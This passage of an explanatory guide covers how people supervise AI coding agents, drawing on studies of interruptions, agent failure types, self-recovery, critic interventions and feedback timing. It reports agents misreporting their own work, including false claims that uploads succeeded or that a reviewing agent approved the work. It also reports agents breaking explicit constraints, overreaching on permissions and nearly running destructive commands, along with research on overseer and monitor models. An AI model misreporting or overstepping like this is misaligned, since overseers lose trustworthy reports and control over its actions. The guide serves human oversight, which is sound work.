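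| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 real interruptions of agents by their users, so the results don't rely on memory. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in only 5% they had changed their requirements. Watching therefore lets a supervisor add what the agent didn't know, as well as stop it doing harm.

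Watching agents is also tiring. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Tracking changes across files and sessions was among the most demanding. Understandably, one interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) admitted to scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked.

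Paying attention may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people looked for errors in the record of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, they missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A supervisor skimming the record can probably tell that an agent is working on the wrong file, but she is much less likely to notice that it has used the wrong one of two date fields.

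### Checking only the result

A supervisor who waits for the result avoids all this effort, and for some errors this works almost as well. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily identified mistakes that caused an automatic check to fail, but they often missed *silent defects*, which passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Many ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

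Professional developers report the same difficulty. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Security problems may go unnoticed as a result. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on the code that users kept and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote practically everything, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing. This gap doesn't prove that closer involvement makes code safer, because the projects may have differed in other ways and a single rule about configuration files produced a third of the findings.

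*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent while it is working, because reviewing its outputs can't reliably catch its errors. This is only partly convincing, since people also miss errors in the record of the work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did respond to a visible failure. The more promising approach is to make silent defects visible by writing tests that fail if they occur. No experiment here tests this advice directly, and it works only for errors the supervisor can foresee.

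Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. Checking legal advice drafted by an agent, by contrast, may take as much expertise as writing it.

### What most often goes wrong

Nobody can look at everything, so it helps to know which problems are common. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer had corrected the agent or objected to its work. It found 16,118, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. The researchers sorted the episodes into seven forms. An episode could have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

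| Form of breakdown | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38.3% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread intent | 27.0% | Taking "pagination" to mean endless scrolling |
| Inaccurate report of its own work | 22.6% | Saying that an upload had succeeded when it hadn't |
| Faulty code | 17.8% | Breaking something that used to work |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.6% | Blaming stored temporary data for an error in one file |
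| Overreach | 10.2% | Treating a question as permission to change the code |
| Badly executed command | 2.9% | Running a check on the wrong target |

A supervisor who reads the code only for bugs is checking for the fourth item on this list, and the first three need other kinds of checks. To find broken constraints, she has to compare the work with what she asked for. In about 74% of these episodes, the agent had clearly received an instruction and failed to follow it, so telling the agent something once doesn't guarantee that it will comply. Misread intent often starts with the supervisor, since the developer had left an important gap in the request in 44% of such cases. She should also check claims in the agent's reports, such as "all tests pass". In 28% of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken a constraint, for example by declaring a condition met when it wasn't.

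The mix of problems depends on how people work. Broken constraints made up 49% of episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs, but 32% in code editors. Faulty code made up 8% of episodes in command-line sessions and 23% in code editors. Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became less frequent, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. If that trend continues, reading code for bugs will become a smaller part of supervision.

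The study includes only errors that users complained about, which is a serious limitation. It misses defects that nobody noticed and small bugs that developers fixed themselves without comment. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some forms of error, particularly faulty code, look rarer than they are. Where the log recorded how a problem ended, the agent had corrected itself in only 3% of cases. But the data exclude errors that agents fixed before anyone objected, so this figure is weak evidence of how often agents recover unaided, or of whether a supervisor who spots an error needs to correct it.

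Reviewers can avoid the blind spot by examining sessions whether or not the user objected. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* did this for 8,600 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one type of case, an agent falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved its work. The 2% is not directly comparable to Tang and colleagues' 23%. Transluce counted severe cases as a share of all sessions, while Tang and colleagues counted inaccurate reports of any severity as a share of episodes where something had already gone wrong.

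In 90.5% of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, the developer lost only time, effort or trust. Only 11 episodes caused hard-to-reverse damage to a system, and in most of those the agent went beyond what the developer had explicitly authorised. This supports requiring approval only for the rare actions that could do lasting harm, and otherwise focusing on whether the agent is doing the right job.

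### What the supervisor needs to know

To notice a broken constraint or a misread request, a supervisor has to know what the right result would look like. Anthropic examined how much such knowledge matters in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more than it corrected them. By this standard, an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert if she tells the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case the script gets wrong.

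Sessions counted as verified successes if the user appeared to have achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Some sessions also *hit trouble*, meaning they contained clear evidence of errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
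| Verified success, sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed with no code written, sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a supervisor seems to need a working knowledge of the subject more than mastery. Being a programmer by profession mattered much less. People in software-related occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%.

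Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month and subject, which rules out some other explanations. But the ratings may have influenced each other, because models judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert as a result. The gap in troubled sessions could exist because experts are better at rescuing a session or because the trouble they run into is easier to fix.

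The measure of success can miss a mistake in the expense-report job. If the agent filtered on the submission date, the tests would pass, the supervisor might thank it, and the session could count as a verified success. A clerk in the accounts office would notice the problem the first time a January lunch appeared under February, even if he couldn't read the code, but he probably wouldn't know that the payroll program depends on `reports.py`. The supervisor knows about both the date and the dependency, but they are so familiar that she may not think to check the agent's work for them.

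### A watch list for the date filter

She can get round this by spending five minutes on a list before the agent starts. It should contain only what this agent could get wrong on this job:

- **The plan.** It should say that the filter uses the receipt date. If it says only "date", she asks which one.
- **The first edit to `filters.py`.** By then the agent should have opened `dates.py`. If it hasn't, it is probably about to write its own conversion.
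- **Any edit to `reports.py`.** She sets the harness to ask her first, and reads the diff to see whether the function that payroll calls still returns its output in the same structure.
- **Any command that would change the live database.** This also needs her approval. A filter only has to read reports, so there should be no such command.
- **Changes to existing tests or to files outside the original five.** Either may be legitimate, but the agent should have a reason.
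- **The final message.** She runs the tests herself and compares each claim with the diff.

She should also put the facts about the receipt date, `dates.py` and payroll in her instruction, but keep them on the list, because agents often break constraints they have been given.

The existing tests can't detect the wrong date field, so she also makes up one old expense report that can. Its receipt date is 03/04/2019 and its submission date is 02/05/2019, both with the day first. She then filters the list one month at a time and sees where the report turns up:

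| Month in 2019 | What the filter is doing |
|---|---|
| April | Using the receipt date and reading it correctly |
| March | Using the receipt date but swapping day and month |
| May | Using the submission date and reading it correctly |
| February | Using the submission date and swapping day and month |

This takes a minute, and she doesn't have to read any code. It gives her no information about payroll, so she still has to read the changes to `reports.py` for that.

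## Deciding whether to correct an error or wait

A supervisor will see an agent make mistakes, such as opening the wrong file or running a command that fails. Whether she should interrupt depends on what the agent would do next without her, which she can't yet know. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who described having to choose between letting a mistaken agent continue, which could spread the error, and restarting it, which lost the good work it had already done.

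Interrupting an agent can also make it fail at a task it would have completed, because it may have been about to fix a mistake or may not have made one. Before stepping in, the supervisor has to consider how likely the agent is to recover and what an interruption might break.

### How often agents recover unaided

Duan and colleagues measured *self-recovery*, in which an agent corrects its own error as it continues working, without outside help. They collected 1,259 trajectories from agents working in desktop programs and on websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked each one, as well as whether the agent had fixed it before the run ended. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors.

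| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Share the agent put right | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median time to recover | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The web tasks used a different model and harness from the desktop tasks, so the type of task may not explain the gap.

Judging by the median recovery times, an agent's chance of recovering falls quickly while an error remains. An agent that has just made an error on a desktop task has about a 55% chance of recovering. If the error is still there two steps later, the chance is roughly 38%, because half of the eventual recoveries would have happened by then. On web tasks, the chance falls from 33% to about 20% after three steps. A supervisor can therefore learn a lot by waiting a few steps, with little downside as long as the error does no damage in the meantime.

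Some models correct their own errors much more often than others. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45.6%. The ranking was the same on tasks where all three made errors. Newer models may well correct their errors more often, but a supervisor would have to check that for her own agent.

The supervisor can also use the current run to decide whether to wait. Once an agent had recovered from an error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time. Another possibility is that some types of error are easy to fix, so an agent that fixes one will usually fix the next. Either way, the supervisor has some reason to wait when the agent repeats a type of error it has already corrected in this run.

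One unrepaired error can ruin a task. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Agents probably both recover and succeed more often on easier tasks, so these figures don't prove that recovery caused the success.

The 55% figure should not reassure the supervisor about the expense-report job, because an agent that clicks on the wrong field sees the wrong page and has a reason to try again, whereas one that filters by the submission date sees a working filter and passing tests. For coding, the true rate probably lies somewhere between 55% and the 3% that Tang and colleagues found among errors developers had complained about. It must depend heavily on whether the agent gets any sign that something is wrong.

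Duan and colleagues also tried to predict recovery at the moment an error occurs. Their program used the goal and up to five recent steps, and it was right on about 75% of 238 test errors, compared with about 61% for always predicting recovery. Depending on the model, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would fail to fix. The predictions are useful but unreliable, and the program had an advantage over a supervisor because the researchers gave it the error's location.

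The study gives an idea of which errors agents leave unrepaired, but it did not test any intervention. An agent that can't fix an error alone may also be unable to fix it after a warning.

### When intervention helps and when it does harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a second model intervenes in an agent's work. They trained a small model, the *critic*, to read each step and estimate the chance that the task would fail. The critic rated steps from failing runs as riskier than steps from successful ones about 94% of the time. When its estimate passed 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The harness could intervene up to three times per task.

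To judge the effect, the researchers ran the same tasks with and without the critic. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention. The *recovery rate* r is the share of those failing tasks that succeed with intervention. The *disruption rate* d is the share of the other tasks, the ones that succeed without intervention, that fail with it. Intervention therefore gains p·r and loses (1 − p)·d:

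change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p·(r + d) > d, so intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

In one run of 100 questions, an agent using the model Qwen-3-8B failed 42 without help. Intervention rescued 7 of those 42 (r is about 0.17) but spoiled 11 of the 58 that the agent would have got right (d is about 0.19). At these rates, intervention improves the results only if the agent fails more than 53% of the time without help. This agent failed 42% of the time, and the critic's intervention left it with four fewer correct answers.

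The rule favours intervention when the agent usually fails. Vasudev and colleagues tried this out on ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, with a pilot of 50 tasks. The agent failed 89% of them, and the researchers estimated r at 0.12 and d at 0.56. The threshold was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 0.82, which the failure rate exceeded. The predicted gain was

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

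or about 4.5 percentage points. This is very close to the best result in the pilot, a gain of 4.7 points, but the pilot also supplied the values of r and d. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best gain was 2.8 points. The agent failed even more often there, about 94% of the time, so the pilot's values would have predicted a gain of about 8 points. The pilot got the direction right and the size wrong. One likely reason is that the agent succeeded at only about five of the 50 pilot tasks per run, which is too few for a good estimate of d.

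The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for any tasks on which someone has measured r and d. Applying it to later tasks means assuming that they will be similar.

The table below gives success rates on all three sets of tasks. HotPotQA questions require combining several facts, and GAIA tasks involve research that may include browsing the web. The researchers tried four versions of the intervention, combining each of the two ways of stepping in with both adjusted and unadjusted risk estimates.

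| Tasks | Agent's model | No intervention | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
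| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version of the intervention beat the unaided agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25 points or more on both. Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of the GAIA tasks without help, yet intervention made it worse, so a high failure rate doesn't justify intervening if the intervention rarely rescues a failing run. GAIA had only 30 tasks, which makes the smaller differences uncertain. An appendix lists 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen-3-8B across HotPotQA and GAIA. Those counts imply a net gain, which doesn't fit the drop in success rates, but the success rates are the safer evidence.

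### Why the critic did so much damage

Every HotPotQA task that the critic spoiled was one the agent would have solved alone in its first two steps. In one case, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer immediately, but the critic intervened. The agent then started searching, and its searches triggered more interventions until it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

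Vasudev and colleagues recommend never intervening before step 2. That makes sense for questions an agent can answer in one step, but a 40-step coding job can't be finished at step 1. On ALFWorld, where tasks are longer, intervening only at later steps removed the benefit for Qwen-3-8B.

Although the critic was excellent at spotting failure, letting it choose when to intervene worked little better than intervening at random. In this comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B scored 57.0% without help, 51.0% with the critic, and 49.0% when the harness intervened equally often but at random moments. The two-point difference could easily be chance. Most of the drop in score came from interrupting the agent at all.

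The researchers also calculated the gain from a perfect critic, one that intervenes only in runs that were going to fail. Because it would never disrupt a success, the gain would be p·r. They compared this with letting the agent try each task twice and always picking the better attempt.

| Agent's model | Gain with perfect failure prediction | Gain from the better of two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 points | 11.0 points |
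| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 points | 11.0 points |

Both columns are upper limits, since real critics make some wrong predictions and real judges sometimes pick the worse attempt. A second attempt is still worth considering when an agent fails by bad luck and tests can distinguish a good result from a bad one. It would help less with the date filter, because the agent could misread "date" the same way both times.

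### How far this applies to an informed supervisor

The critic's interventions were crude. Its standard warning contained only a statement that the agent's action might lead to failure and a request to reconsider. But a supervisor can supply a missing fact, for example that payroll depends on `reports.py`. Also, none of the three agents used a leading model.

Vasudev and colleagues argue that r and d depend mainly on the agent. If they are right, a better-informed supervisor would do little better than their critic. But other experiments suggest that the intervention matters a great deal.

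Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained a small model to check each action of a coding agent before the action ran. The checker could allow the action, send it back with a specific objection, or pause the agent to ask a person for missing information or permission. On 50 tasks from real software projects, an agent using Qwen3-Coder solved 15 without help and 22 with the checker. It solved eight tasks that it had failed without help and failed one that it had solved. With another critic, which gave feedback every five steps, the same agent solved one task that it had failed without help and failed six that it had solved.

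Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) made an even closer comparison in *Sentry*. At 200 points where their system had detected a problem, they continued two copies of the run. One copy received a diagnosis and advice drawn from earlier recoveries, and the other received neither. Within ten steps, 60.5% of the guided copies had recovered, compared with 33.5% of the unguided ones. In 66 pairs only the guided copy recovered, and in 12 only the unguided one did.

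These counts are enough to work out r, d and the threshold for each intervention:

| Intervention | Agent's model | r | d | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues' critic (ALFWorld pilot) | Qwen-3-8B | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Feedback every five steps | Qwen3-Coder | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Specific objection before an action runs | Qwen3-Coder | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Diagnosis with advice (recovery within ten steps) | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

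The two middle rows are the most informative because they share the same agent and tasks. One kind of intervention would be worthwhile only if the agent failed 93% of the time, while the other would be worthwhile at 23%. The exact values are uncertain because they rest on a handful of tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that changing only how their checker reused earlier computations cut the number of solved tasks from 22 to 18. Still, the gap between 22 solved tasks with their checker and 10 with the other critic is too large to attribute to the agent alone. The checker also helped a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but less, raising its total from 30 tasks to 33.

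The last row counts repaired errors, while the others count completed tasks. Ji and colleagues' own system judged the repairs, and it agreed with human reviewers 82% of the time. The guided copy had a higher final task score in 74 pairs and a lower one in 25, and the rest were ties.

Even specific advice can do harm when the agent doesn't need it. Ji and colleagues removed the part of their system that checks whether help is necessary, so advice arrived at every scheduled check. In a simulated online shop, the agent's average score fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 it achieved with no help.

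Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on ALFWorld in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. They gave an agent either an accurate or an out-of-date description of its surroundings, then made it look again. Among 106 tasks with the out-of-date description, looking again turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the description was accurate, it turned two failures into successes and six successes into failures. In a separate set of 67 tasks, telling the agent to rethink its plan without looking did worst. It lowered performance by 15 points when nothing was wrong and raised it by only 1.5 points when something was.

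New information cannot account for all of the benefit of an intervention. Looking again helped almost as much when the researchers hid the result from the agent (10.4 points) as when they showed it (13.4 points). Some of the benefit may come from interrupting the agent's run of actions.

None of these experiments involved a person who knew something the agent couldn't find out. Such a person should be able to rescue more tasks than an automatic critic, because she can supply the missing fact. But she can still disrupt a good run if she misjudges what the agent is doing. Explaining more may not prevent this, since more detailed warnings made MiniMax-M2.1 do even worse.

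A supervisor may also overestimate how much her corrections help if she judges them by how often things went well afterwards, since some agents would have recovered anyway. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic system that corrects coding agents at Meta. After a single correction, agents stopped misbehaving and made progress in 91% of cases, but that figure includes any that would have recovered without it, as a third of the unguided copies did in Ji and colleagues' experiment. When Nanda and colleagues turned the system on for a random half of their users' traffic, engineers had to step in only 4.2% less often per session. Sometimes the correction arrived after the agent had already recovered.

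### Errors that nobody can undo

A supervisor can safely wait only while someone can still repair the damage. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 failed coding runs by estimating the agent's chance of success from different points in each run. The step that contributed most to the failure came a median of 28% of the way through, or around step 11 of a 40-step run. The point of no return came a median of six steps later, but in a quarter of the runs the gap was 30 steps or more.

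Zhao and colleagues cite figures that show a similar gap in a larger set of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. In half of these runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The runs became unrecoverable around step 12, but the first visible sign of failure appeared only around step 16. A supervisor who waited for that sign would often step in too late for the agent to recover by itself.

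These gaps of five or six steps are long enough for a supervisor to wait the two or three steps that a typical recovery takes. The comparison is rough because the recovery times come from desktop and web tasks, while the points of no return come from coding tasks.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), which studies command-line agents, also uses "unrecoverable" in a limited sense, for errors from which the researchers never saw the agent recover. A person may still be able to fix them. If the agent has built ten edits on a bad decision, the supervisor can restore the earlier version of the code and lose only the time spent on the edits. She can't undo a sent email or the deletion of a live record that has no backup. She needs to catch errors like these before the step runs, because the agent can't reverse them even if it notices the mistake one step later.

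### A rule for deciding when to interrupt

The following rule is the author's own, and nobody has tested it. Let s be the chance that the agent will recover by itself, L the extra loss from correcting the error later instead of now, and c the cost of interrupting. The supervisor should interrupt if

(1 − s)·L > c

If the supervisor interrupts, she loses c, which includes the time it takes to write the correction and the risk of derailing the agent. If she waits, the agent fixes the error itself with probability s. Otherwise she has to correct it later and loses an extra L, so she loses (1 − s)·L on average by waiting. She should therefore interrupt when (1 − s)·L > c, with L and c measured in the same unit, such as minutes of work. This rule assumes that her correction would work, so if she doubts that, she should reduce the left-hand side.

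Zhao and colleagues used similar considerations to label their checker's training examples: whether the problem seriously threatened the task, whether the agent had already noticed it and begun to recover, and what loss an intervention would prevent. Their results suggest that c can be small for a coding agent that receives a specific objection. Two versions of the checker raised fewer false alarms but missed more real errors, and the agent solved 17 and 18 tasks with them instead of 22. The researchers think an agent can sometimes recognise a harmless false alarm and carry on.

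The supervisor of the expense-report job might face the three situations below. All the numbers are invented guesses, in minutes where they measure time.

| What the agent is doing | s | L | (1 − s)·L | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code for the reminder emails | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | Wait |
| About to delete reports from the live database | 0.95 | 480 | 24 | 3 | Interrupt |
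| Building the filter on the submission date | 0.05 | 30 | 28.5 | 3 | Interrupt |

Reading the reminder-email code changes no files and wastes perhaps two minutes. Interrupting would do more harm, so the supervisor should wait even if she is certain the agent won't realise its mistake. If the agent starts copying that code into `filters.py`, L goes up and she has to reconsider.

The deletion could happen if the agent tried to clear away its own test data while connected to the live database. Restoring last night's backup and re-entering the day's claims would take a full working day, so even if the supervisor is almost sure that the agent would check the connection first, she should interrupt unless the chance of a timely check is above 99.4%. If there is no backup, no realistic chance of a timely check would be high enough to justify waiting. Her watch list already requires her approval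 for any command that changes the live database. This also makes interrupting less disruptive, because the agent has already stopped to wait for her answer.

She could undo the submission-date error at any time, but it produces no error messages for the agent to react to, so s is close to zero and each further edit adds to the work the agent will have to redo. A mistyped command that fails three times in a row looks much worse on the screen, but the agent can react to the failures.

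## Choosing the moment to step in

A supervisor who decides that an agent needs help also has to decide when to give it. Early on, little work depends on the error, but later she and the agent will both know more about the job. Teachers face a similar choice, which psychologists have studied for decades.

### Immediate and delayed feedback

Immediate feedback may stop a learner from memorising a mistake, but delayed feedback may give the learner time to forget it, so that it no longer competes with the right answer. Kulik and Kulik (1988) combined 53 studies and found that immediate feedback usually worked better with real classroom quizzes, while delayed feedback usually worked better in experiments on learning the content of a test. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, describe the advantage of delay as fairly robust for multiple-choice tests in controlled settings.

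Later work suggests that timing makes little difference on average. *ManyClasses 1* (2021) compared immediate feedback on assignments with feedback a few days later in 38 college classes. The estimated effect on later performance was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Timing can still matter in a single course. The Learning Scientists, a website on the psychology of learning, describes a classroom experiment in which students who got delayed feedback did about 8% better on exam questions that applied the material to new problems. Those students disliked the delay and thought it hadn't helped them learn or had even hurt, so a learner's preference is a poor guide to timing.

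In most of this research, the learner had already finished answering. An experiment by Albert Corbett and John Anderson comes closer to supervising an agent, because their computer tutor for programming, known for teaching the language Lisp, could interrupt students as they worked. Shute (2007), in a review of research on feedback, describes the four versions they compared:

- The tutor stepped in at every error and made the student correct it before continuing.
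- The tutor marked the error immediately but let the student decide when to correct it.
- The tutor gave feedback only when the student asked.
- The tutor gave no step-by-step help.

Students using the strictest version, which corrected errors immediately, finished the exercises fastest. On later tests, they did about as well as students using the other two helpful versions.

Other experiments found that delaying feedback slows practice but improves later performance. In a 1992 study by Schroth, waiting up to 30 seconds before giving feedback slowed students' learning of a concept but helped them apply it a week later. In a 1989 study of a simple timing movement, people who got feedback after every attempt did better during practice than those who got it after every 15 attempts, but remembered the skill less well. The second finding is doubtful as a general rule because *Meta-analysis of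 reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* did not find the expected benefit across experiments of this kind.

Shute tentatively concludes that delayed feedback may be better for applying knowledge to new problems, while immediate feedback may be more efficient in the short run, particularly for skills such as programming. Santosh Mathan and Kenneth Koedinger, who built a tutor with delayed feedback, concluded in a 2002 research review that the best timing depends on the task and the learner's ability.

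Feedback may also help more at a break in the work than in the middle of it. *Supporting learning from text* (Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong, 2019) combined 104 comparisons involving 6,124 readers. Feedback helped most directly after people read a text, and less while they were reading.

### Finishing this task or learning for the next

These mixed results reflect a conflict that education researchers call the *assistance dilemma*, which Koedinger and Vincent Aleven explored in 2007. Help gets a learner through the current problem, but it can also take away the reasoning that would have prepared him for the next one. A master tailor may let an apprentice sew a collar on badly because the lesson is worth more than the wasted cloth.

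Whether to correct an error early or let the learner struggle with it is much less of a dilemma when the learner is an agent with fixed weights. The model learns nothing lasting from the struggle, and the supervisor can save a note for later jobs once this one is finished. Correcting the error early therefore loses no lesson, and she can step in when it best serves the current task.

She may still have reason to wait, because the agent might correct itself, as the previous section described, or find facts in its reading that improve her advice. Both are reasons to wait for information, so they no longer apply once she knows what is wrong and the agent shows no sign of noticing.

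### Leaving the timing to judgement

The simplest approach is to watch the work and step in when it seems right. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played a student solving 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Four larger models each acted as the teacher. The teacher had the correct solution and saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send one message, and the student then continued with the advice.

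The teachers stepped in on 90% of problems, on average after only 18% of the student's reasoning. In code debugging and brain teasers, two of the four teachers typically stepped in after the first 50 characters, less than a line of text. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. In a separate check on code debugging, telling it to intervene only if truly necessary made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash stepped in less often, on 37% of the mathematics problems.

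On balance the help was useful, turning a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of interventions and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%, a net gain of about 20 percentage points. In another condition, the teachers saw all of the student's reasoning, and whether the answer was right, before deciding where they would have stepped in. They then intervened on 54% of problems, on average 56% of the way through, and turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 1.2% of interventions. No supervisor of a running agent has that much information, but the result suggests that the teachers interrupted successful students because they couldn't tell who would succeed.

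Help on one problem did not reliably carry over to the next. Teo and colleagues gave the student a related problem while the earlier problem and the teacher's advice were still in its context. Accuracy was 2 points lower in mathematics, 4 points lower in code debugging and 4 points higher in brain teasers than when the student started fresh. None of these differences was statistically significant. A supervisor therefore can't assume that an agent will apply a correction to a similar job, even if the correction is still in its context.

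The researchers also asked 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of them worked under the same conditions as the models, with the reasoning appearing piece by piece:

| On the same 30 puzzles | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point in the student's reasoning | 74% | 24% |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded alone | 37% | 72% |
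| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

People were more patient, perhaps partly because typing a message takes effort. The comparison covers when people stepped in and what they wrote, but not whether their later interventions worked better. The student was also a small simulated one, and brain teasers are much shorter than coding jobs. Still, anyone who uses a second model as a supervisor should expect it to step in too soon, and very early interruptions caused much of the harm in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments.

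Human judgement has a different weakness, because people disagree about when to step in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three annotators the record of a coding agent's 56 actions on one bug. They followed the same written instructions to mark each action where they thought someone should have told the agent to pause, reflect or clarify. The annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. Of the 23 different actions they marked, 17 had only one person's mark and none had all three.

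Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.047, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means chance-level agreement. One pair agreed fairly well, but another agreed less than chance would predict. The annotators also differed over the type of help, with one mostly asking for clarification and the others rarely doing so.

The exact figure means little because it comes from one trajectory and three people. The agent also fixed the bug in the end, so there may have been no obviously correct place to interrupt. Even so, there may be no single right moment for a supervisor to step in. It may be more practical to choose a signal in advance and look closely at the work whenever that signal appears.

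### Regular checks and warning signs

The simplest signal is a clock or a step counter. SWE-PRM, a 2025 system for coding agents, has a second model review the recent work every five steps. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar overseer in an agent called SICA. By default, the overseer checks on the agent every 30 seconds or when certain events occur. It can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, stop it.

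A fixed schedule takes no account of what the agent is doing. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an adviser modelled on SWE-PRM. After step 5, the adviser told the agent to keep looking for the faulty file. At step 10, the agent opened exactly the right place, but the adviser wrongly concluded that it hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring. The adviser suggested a repair after step 15, when the agent had already decided to finish.

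Checking more often helps some runs and is wasted on others. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) started with 300 bug-fixing tasks, 145 of which an agent using GPT-5-mini had solved alone. They then ran the agent again with a monitor that gave advice at fixed intervals. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed, it solved 37 with advice every 3 steps and 22 with advice every 15. On the tasks it had solved before, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval they tried. Some results in both groups would have changed on a second attempt even without advice, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the advice. A supervisor also can't know in advance which type of run she is watching.

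Cadence adjusts how often a monitor checks the agent during a run. The first check comes after five steps, and the interval grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20, whenever the agent needs only light advice. If the monitor has to reject the agent's next action, the interval returns to five. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 42.3% of tasks this way, compared with 17.0% alone. With the same monitor checking every five steps, it solved 42.0%. The flexible schedule reduced the number of checks by about a quarter, from 8.0 per task to 5.9, but the agent did not clearly solve more tasks.

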